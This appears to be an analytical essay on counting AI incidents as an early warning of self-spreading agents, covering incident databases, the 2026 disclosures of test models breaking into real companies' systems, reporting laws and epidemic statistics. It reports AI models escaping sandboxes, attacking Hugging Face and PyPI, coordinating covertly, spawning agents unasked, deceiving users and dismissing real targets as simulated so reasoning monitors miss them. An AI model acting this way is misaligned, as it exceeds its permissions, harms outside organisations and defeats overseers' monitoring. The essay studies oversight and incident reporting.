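A working copy needs the model's weights, the very large set of numbers learned in training, and a machine powerful enough to run them. Harmful instructions could spread without either. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), whose blog keeps a dated list of AI break-ins, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on this possibility. OpenAI's agents, running in isolated computing environments, found that they could leave each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that email or shared documents could spread such instructions between people's personal agents. R would then be the average number of agents that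 each hijacked agent hijacks.

Existing records count neither copies nor hijacked agents. They count incidents, a much broader category that mostly has nothing to do with spreading.

### Public databases

The AI Incident Database is the older of two widely used collections. Its founder, McGregor, started work on it in late 2018 and modeled it on aviation's archives of past accidents (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it belongs. The entries include a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a license plate and deepfakes that got past a bank's identity checks.

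The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. It groups news articles about the same event into one entry, with a summary and classification that it labels as AI-generated. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard.

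An incident can enter either collection only if somebody notices it, realizes that an AI system was involved and makes it public.

Automatic sorting also adds errors. In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and the OECD's monitor produced two entries for what appears to be the same event. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) lists the harm as reputational and notes that no damage occurred. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists it as economic or property harm, because the model altered the other company's systems. The first entry also gives the AI system's task as detecting anomalies, which does not describe breaking into a computer. An analyst counting property damage would include or exclude this event depending on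 which entry they used.

The date of an entry can also differ from the dates of the incidents it covers. Another entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated September 1 but covers break-ins between April and July. A monthly chart based on entry dates would put them all in September.

McGregor calls the AI Incident Database the world's standard measure of real-world AI harms, but writes that its editors still constantly refine the criteria for what to include. Changes in the criteria make totals from different years hard to compare, even if press coverage stays the same. The entries are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, but a rising total is much weaker evidence that the harm is becoming more common, because journalists may be paying more attention to it.

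The entries also say little about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that these databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. They want investigators to have access to three kinds of information:

- logs of the agent's activity
- documentation of the system, and access to it
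- details of the tools the agent used

Suppose a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger. A news story might report only the leak, while the log would show the page's instructions and how the agent interpreted them. Logs would matter even more for estimating R, because they could show whether one agent had started another, much as contact tracing helps epidemiologists learn who infected whom.

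### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers hold the logs, and in 2026 several of them disclosed incidents that nobody else had reported. The first disclosure came on July 21, when OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later found that the models had been using an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

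The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 old test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day the company had found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered real organizations' systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by a testing company called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

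Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Other developers had also used Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Meta confirmed its case on August 5 (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*), and OpenAI disclosed a case involving Irregular at about the same time. Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

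| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September 9 | 7 to 8 months |
| Meta, one company | Before August | Late July, according to Irregular | August 5 | Unknown |
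| Google, three companies | May | Late July | September 18 | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 9 | 12 weeks |

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. The false tip did not involve hacking. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the tip. Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes.

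The published record shows a burst of incidents from late July onward, although the earliest dates from January. OpenAI's disclosure and the searches that followed caused much of the burst. Nine of the incidents, involving four developers, came from tests that the same company ran or built. They look like separate cases in a database but had a common source, like illnesses among people who ate at the same restaurant.

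People outside the AI developers also began searching for incidents. In September, four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents going back to May 12. Three of the four researchers also reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack.

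Even a large search can miss cases. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organization, and identified the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That result did not rule out milder cases, and a month later Anthropic disclosed the police tip and the visa applications.

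Some incidents are harder to detect because of how the model behaves. In one of the July cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library for the Python programming language, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic considers this case the most worrying of the four. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to treat the events as simulated. If models got better at justifying their actions in their reasoning, such monitors would report fewer incidents even as behavior worsened.

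Anthropic also changed its interpretation of its incidents. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the incidents showed two forms of misalignment: recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. A database that recorded the cause in July would no longer match the company's account.

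There is no agreed unit for counting incidents. The first three incidents took place in six test runs, four of which attacked the same organization. The malicious package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers. An analyst could therefore count three incidents, six runs or 15 computers. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported 19 instances of unauthorized action in 122 test attempts. Counted the same way, Anthropic's first review would have had about four cases per 100,000 runs. Even then, the two rates would not be comparable, because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access.

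None of the incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Google and Meta involved self-sustaining copying. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out of its test environment in any of the first three of its incidents, and that all four involved a single instance of the model working alone. The package on PyPI ran on other people's computers, but it contained attack code, not a copy of Claude. Google's and Meta's accounts describe models breaking into other companies' systems, and neither mentions copying. A count of these incidents gives some indication of how often tests go wrong and how often developers look, but no information about R.

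### What cloud providers and other platforms can see

An AI agent that copied itself would need computers to run on, so cloud providers might see copies that the developer could not. A provider knows which account rented a machine, who is paying, how hard the processors are working, and how much data goes in and out, but it does not normally inspect what a customer runs.

The attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of this view. According to Willison's account of Hugging Face's technical report, the agent ran its campaign for about five days from a sandbox hosted by the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said a customer had left the sandbox open for anyone on the internet to run code in, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. From Modal's side, the agent was using a customer's resources in a way the customer had accidentally permitted. A copied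 agent on a stolen or carelessly secured account would look much the same to a cloud provider.

Hugging Face, the victim, published its first account on July 16, five days before OpenAI. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's malicious package automatically, but the PyPI team learned from Anthropic that the incident was part of an AI test. Without Anthropic's logs, the package would have looked like ordinary malware. A platform may therefore catch an incident without recording that it involved AI. Public health has the same problem when a doctor treats a patient successfully without identifying the infection.

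AI developers are also hosts when customers use a model on the developer's servers, and they can observe much more than a cloud provider. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a report on people who had used Claude for cyberattacks over the previous six months, including suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals. The report presents "some of those cases," so it does not give a total. It also covers deliberate misuse by people, not agents exceeding their instructions. This kind of monitoring works only while the model runs where the developer can see it, so the developer would lose track of a model that had copied its weights to somebody else's machine, just when counting it became most important.

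Cloud providers' legal duties mostly concern their own services. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires providers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident is significant if it could seriously disrupt the service, cause large financial losses or do considerable damage to others. A stray agent that quietly used one customer's account would probably not qualify.

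### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
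| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | "Without undue delay," with deadlines of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code of practice |

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
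- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

On the published facts, the 2026 break-ins probably did not meet this standard. Nobody died or was injured, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. If a model copied its weights to an outside computer and nobody was hurt, the incident would not fall into the first category, so the developer would have to report it only if the model had used the kind of deception described in the fourth. New York's law follows California's closely, so it probably has a similar gap.

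The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring a case report for copying. It lists the "self-exfiltration" of a model's weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer should report within five days of learning of it. The code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the underlying duty in the AI Act applies either way. Ezell and colleagues noted that the code's third draft called for analyzing an incident's root causes but didn't explain how to do so or what information to use.

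The reports go to authorities, not the public. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027. An outside analyst would therefore get only yearly totals, which contain almost no information about how quickly fluctuations fade, even when an epidemic is well reported.

All three laws place the duty to report on the developer. Testing companies such as Irregular, businesses that deploy somebody else's model, and cloud providers would not have to report. Smaller models are also exempt, including those that anybody can download and run. McGregor adds that the infrastructure for collecting and analyzing reports on a large scale does not yet exist.

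Some US lawmakers are pushing for a broader federal reporting system. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define terms such as "incident," "hazard" and "failure" and create a path to federal reporting. In an August letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, and argued that the country could not wait for a more serious incident before acting.

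### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

Google and Anthropic differed in how they voluntarily disclosed similar incidents. Both learned in late July that their models had broken into real systems because of the same testing company's error. Anthropic published its findings within a week. Google informed the affected companies but, as The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports, decided that the incidents did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them seven weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google reasoned that the incidents caused no damage and did not show misalignment. Gemini had also stopped when it determined that the companies were real, unlike some of the Claude models.

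This is a defensible judgment about one company's case, but it makes the count depend on what each company considers worth publishing. A law requiring companies to report incidents above a fixed threshold would remove much of that discretion, and it would keep companies that disclose incidents from looking worse than those that don't.

The case for voluntary reporting starts with liability. McGregor explains that a written account of how a product harmed somebody is what the injured person's lawyers want to find. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies therefore have a reason not to document AI harms, although many collect bug reports and user complaints that serve some of the same purposes. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that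 never searches its old logs has nothing to report. A reporting duty could therefore make companies even more reluctant to document harms, including through voluntary searches like Anthropic's, which covered 481 million transcripts.

Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. American airlines and pilots must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. They can also report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations that they report to NASA within ten days. Because NASA has no power to penalize anyone, pilots have less reason to hide an error from it. But nobody knows what share of errors pilots report, and NASA warns that its reports cannot show how common a problem is.

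Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, look for lessons for AI in nine case studies of safety-critical industries. They treat the choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting as one of several that have to fit together, along with who receives the reports, whether the people reporting stay anonymous, whether near misses count, and what happens after a report. They discuss mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of a system, and they distinguish agencies that regulate an industry from agencies that do not. They aim to show which choices suit which goals, and do not recommend one design for every purpose.

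Learning from incidents and counting them call for different kinds of reporting. A confidential system can collect the reasoning logs that Ezell and colleagues want, and a handful of detailed reports may be enough to fix a fault like Irregular's. Counting requires the same kinds of events to enter the record at a steady rate, which favors a mandatory reporting threshold. But a threshold high enough to be politically acceptable may exclude nearly every incident. If developers had to report only deaths and injuries, the count would have stayed at zero through the 2026 break-ins.

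McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents. Agencies already coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, companies are used to the process, and a security report does not imply that a product injured somebody. Security reporting would suit break-ins like Gemini's, but it would probably not have captured the false murder tip in Philadelphia, since Claude filled in a public form.

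## What the epidemic results imply for counts of AI incidents

No published study appears to have calculated the variance, autocorrelation or any other sign of critical slowing down from counts of AI incidents, so applying the epidemic results to these counts is an argument by analogy. The argument also concerns a situation that has not yet arisen, because R describes agents that copy themselves or hijack one another, and existing databases contain hardly any such cases.

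The closest study borrows from public health in a different way. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted types of incident in the AI Incident Database into six phases, from no known cases to rare and under control. They also considered a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Its branching ratio, the average number of events each event triggers, corresponds to R. They rejected the model because the data were too sparse, with no incidents in 57% of the months in their record of autonomous vehicle incidents.

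Two other lines of work are related. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) applies the theory to drones rather than to incident counts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for seven warning signs, such as an AI system covertly pursuing its own goals, but these are behaviors rather than trends in a time series.

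### How each distortion carries over

The reporting probability p is low for AI incidents, and its exact value is usually unknown. Autonomous vehicles are an exception, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues had 793 of these reports, while the AI Incident Database held 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from 2014 to early 2025. Even if all 75 were collisions in California, the database would have captured fewer than one in ten of the reported collisions.

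The monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of only 0.12. Missing cases could partly explain this, because the correlation would be about 0.3 if crashes were independent and the database recorded a random tenth of them. The remaining difference may be due to chance or to journalists not picking crashes at random.

Press attention can also make p rise when the true number of cases is falling. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the database did not show the fall in Cruise's collisions. Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident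 Database told TIME that growing media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise in recorded incidents.

Counts of incidents involving agents are ambiguous in the same way. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems acting against their users' wishes or hiding what they did. It found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts about such behavior grew 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold, so greater interest seems to explain only part of the increase. The rest could come from worse behavior, wider use of agents, or users posting better evidence, and the study cannot separate these.

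A new reporting law would abruptly change the reporting probability p, and such a jump distorts even the normalized second factorial moment while it is in the analysis window.

Reporting old incidents in batches resembles the erratic reporting in the epidemic simulations. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) counts the whole X study, which covered five months of rising numbers, as one incident dated March 27. Batching can also inflate the count for a single week, as when one company searches its old logs and adds several months of incidents at once.

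Counting incidents by the date they occurred instead of the date they were reported can greatly change the statistics. Autonomous vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the record. When Abraham and colleagues counted by report date, the variance was at least 12 times the mean. When they counted by incident date, it was 1.2 times the mean, and the long-term trend changed from falling to rising. Several articles about one incident may account for part of the difference. An analyst who treated these as counts of an infection would infer long chains of transmission from the counts by report date and almost none from the counts by incident date.

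False cases are a larger problem for AI than for measles. An estimate of R for self-copying agents would ideally count only agents running outside anyone's control, so ordinary software faults and attacks run by people are false cases. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of recorded incidents caused by people and the share that were intentional have both grown every year since 2021.

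In Arnold and Ferrari's simulations, false cases harmed early warning most when they came in large, recurring outbreaks. False AI cases probably come in similar bursts. A faulty software update affects many users at once, and criminals who find a method that works repeat it until somebody blocks it. Both would produce runs of high counts even if no agent spread to another machine.

Monthly totals may also be far too coarse. The UK AI Security Institute's paper, which Willison quotes, dates its agents' unauthorized activity to July 25–28, so a single monthly total would include all of it. Suppose self-copying agents each ran for six hours before somebody shut them down. At R = 0.9, fluctuations in their number would have a decay time of 2.5 days. Even if the record included every agent, the lag-1 autocorrelation of monthly totals would be below 0.05. R could also rise from a safe level to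 above 1 between one total and the next.

### An invented example

The formulas from O'Dea and Drake show how these problems could affect counts of AI incidents. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these rates for AI agents.

Suppose one agent a week escapes from a developer's systems (ν = 1 per week) and each escaped agent or copy runs for a week on average (η = 1 per week). The public record captures 2% of them (p = 0.02), and an agency publishes a total every four weeks, or 13 totals a year. The table compares a rise in R with a fivefold improvement in reporting.

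| | R = 0.5, p = 0.02 | R = 0.9, p = 0.02 | R = 0.5, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases per year | 104 | 520 | 104 |
| Expected reports per year | 2.1 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Index of dispersion | 1.05 | 1.63 | 1.23 |

Most analysts would notice a rise from two reports a year to ten, but they could not tell from the count alone whether AI agents had come much closer to spreading on their own or journalists had become more interested in covering them.

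The autocorrelation is 0.30 if transmission has risen and 0.06 if reporting has improved, but an estimate from 13 totals has a typical error of about 0.28, which is too large to reliably distinguish the two explanations. The agency would need about 70 totals for the difference to reach twice the typical error. Collecting them would take more than five years, and R would have to stay at 0.9 throughout.

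The starting point is just as hard to measure. At R = 0.5, a year's record would contain at most one report about 40% of the time, too few for a meaningful autocorrelation. Allowing for the variation that a one-year window misses, the index of dispersion would rise by about 0.4 as R went from 0.5 to 0.9, which is roughly its typical error, so it does not solve the problem.

### Where the analogy may fail

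The example assumes that agents escape at a steady average rate, but the number of agents in use and developers' precautions both change quickly. Economists face a similar difficulty with bankruptcies, where one firm's failure can cause others but a recession can also cause many separate failures. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) therefore adjusts its series for outside variation, such as the economic cycle, before estimating the branching ratio.

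Without such an adjustment, the error can be large. One standard estimate of the branching ratio is 1 minus the square root of the ratio of the mean to the variance. Suppose independent incidents average two a month for a year and then, because more people use agents, ten a month for the next year. The 24 monthly counts would have a mean of about 6 and a variance of about 22. The estimated branching ratio would be 0.48, which would wrongly imply that about half the incidents had triggered another.

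The birth-death-immigration process also assumes that infected individuals act independently, whereas copies of a model share the same weights and the same faults. In the 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one model, Claude Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. The 19 actions occurred in only 10 runs, but would have been spread over about 18 if they had been independent and equally likely in every run. This clustering makes the index of dispersion across runs at least 1.8, even though there was no transmission between runs.

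Shared faults also affect how agents stop. In the epidemic model, each infection ends at its own random time. A single security update could shut down every copy of an agent at once, and a newly discovered flaw in common software could let every copy spread on the same day. The decay time would then be a poor measure of how close R was to 1.

Agents might also avoid being noticed, so that p falls as they spread, whereas p usually rises during an outbreak. In the invented example, suppose that R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the number of escaped agents fivefold, while p falls from 2% to 0.4%. There would still be about two public reports a year, and the autocorrelation would rise only from 0.01 to 0.09, so neither would give any warning of the increase.

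Some agents already conceal what they do. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and was deceptive to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. These figures do not measure how common concealment is, because the compilers selected 18 of the cases from more than 100 examples of cheating for being interesting.

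The warning statistics would fail if R changed suddenly, even with perfect data, as they did in epidemic simulations with rapid changes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list about ten launches of agent models and software during their five-month study, or one every two weeks. If a new model could copy itself much better than its predecessor, R might jump from 0.5 to 1.5 on the day of its release, without passing through the values at which fluctuations last longer.

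Abraham and colleagues found an abrupt change of this kind in incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After adjusting for press attention and the popularity of deepfake software, incidents stayed below their average for five years, jumped in March 2022, and remained high for the next 43 months. They link the jump to the release of better tools. The date is uncertain because it depends on their adjustments, and the unadjusted numbers did not surge until 2023. The jump is evidence that AI incidents can increase abruptly, but it is not evidence that R can, because deepfakes do not copy themselves.

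### What machine logs could add

AI incidents are easier to detect than infections in one respect. An agent running on a company's servers usually leaves a dated log of its actions, while a person with a mild infection may leave no trace in any medical record. None of the agents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. However, the catalog could not include agents that nobody caught, and according to the catalog, companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents.

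Better data would make a large difference in the invented example. If logs captured half of all cases and analysts counted them weekly, the autocorrelation would rise from 0.22 at R = 0.5 to 0.76 at R = 0.9. With 52 weekly counts, that rise is nearly four times the typical error, while the rise in the public record is about the same size as its typical error.

Logs could also show where each agent came from, which would make the warning statistics less necessary. Investigators could then estimate R from the share of agents that came from outside, as epidemiologists do with imported measles cases. If investigators were equally likely to detect agents from outside and agents started by other agents, they would expect the second kind to make up about 10 of 20 detected agents at R = 0.5 and about 18 at R = 0.9.

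Some public transcripts already contain this kind of information. In one post collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a Gemini agent that was only supposed to plan reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. In another, an agent named JARVIS reportedly set up a new agent, VISION, without asking its user. Each report describes a single step within one user's systems and relies on that user's account, but a log of the same events would record which agent started the other.

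How much investigators could learn from the logs depends on how the agents spread. If harmful instructions passed from one personal agent to another, the hijacked agents might all still be running on their developers' servers, where logs exist. If a model copied its weights to somebody else's computer, investigators might have only a cloud provider's indirect measures, such as processor use. Indirect measures can fail even when taken frequently, as hive temperatures did in the analysis by Proverbio and colleagues.

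Logs also help only if somebody examines them. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been active across four calendar days. A quick response would lower R, as isolating diagnosed patients does, so a series of counts would reflect the investigators' work as well as the agents' ability to spread.

### What each remedy repairs

Fixed definitions address false cases and changes in what a database accepts. In the X study, an AI model scored the evidence for each incident from 0 to 9, and only those scoring at least 5 counted. Of the 698 incidents counted, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the minimum to 6 would have left 182. A slight change in how strictly the model scored could therefore create or erase a trend. A stable definition would prevent this, but incidents would still be missing from the count. When McGregor and the database's other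 editors refine their criteria, they could apply both the old and new rules for a year so that analysts can measure the effect.

Recording when each incident happened, as well as when it became public, removes the false bursts that batches create. But as with late case reports, counts for the most recent months will be too low. Abraham and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying recent deepfake counts by up to five. Such a correction restores the average but amplifies chance variation, because one known incident becomes five while a count of zero stays at zero. About 98% of deepfake incidents since 2021 entered the record within four months, so an analyst could instead leave out the last four months. For break-ins that take longer to become public, the longer wait would defeat the purpose of early warning.

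Counting the systems that could have had an incident helps distinguish wider use from worse behavior. Between December 2020 and November 2024, autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents was roughly flat, while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though not significantly in statistical terms. Some of the 39 incidents happened outside California, so the state's true rate was probably lower. A similar measure for AI agents might be incidents per million tasks.

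For agents that hijack one another, however, dividing case counts by the amount of use could hide the danger. If each agent exchanges messages with twice as many others, a hijacked agent has twice as many potential victims, and R could rise from 0.6 to 1.2 even if each message is no more likely to succeed. An agency would therefore need the total number of cases, the rate, and some measure of how many other agents each agent contacts.

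Parallel series from several companies reduce random error, but only if the companies' incidents are independent. The break-ins of 2026 came largely from one testing company's mistake, so averaging the affected developers' counts would have reinforced a shared error. The gain is also small when reports are rare. In the invented example at R = 0.5, a company would have two reports in the same four-week period only about once every five years. Even 100 companies would provide about 21 such pairs a year for estimating the normalized second factorial moment.

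Separate series for each company are more useful than a combined one for locating a change. When Abraham and colleagues analyzed California's collision reports by company, a standard statistical test found the break in Cruise's series within three months of the company's suspension. An agency tracking each AI developer separately could likewise see that a rise in incidents began with one company's new model or its decision to search its logs.

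Unlike these measures, a comparison of independent sources can show how many cases are missing. Suppose that developers find 60 escaped agents in a year, cloud providers find 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers found 12 of the providers' 40, so their p is about 30%, and the true total is about 60/0.30, or 200. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether p was changing, which no statistic based on a single series can do reliably.

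The two sources have to find cases independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely heavily on the news, so both are likely to include widely covered incidents and miss obscure ones. Their overlap would make reporting look more complete than it is. Developers and cloud providers also warn each other about incidents. If such warnings raised the overlap in the example from 12 to 24, the estimated total would drop from 200 to 100. Analysts would therefore need to know who first detected each case. Both sides would also have to record enough detail to tell when they had found the same agent.

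The method also needs fairly complete sources. Two independent public records that each captured 2% of 520 cases would share 0.2 cases on average, and in most years they would share none.
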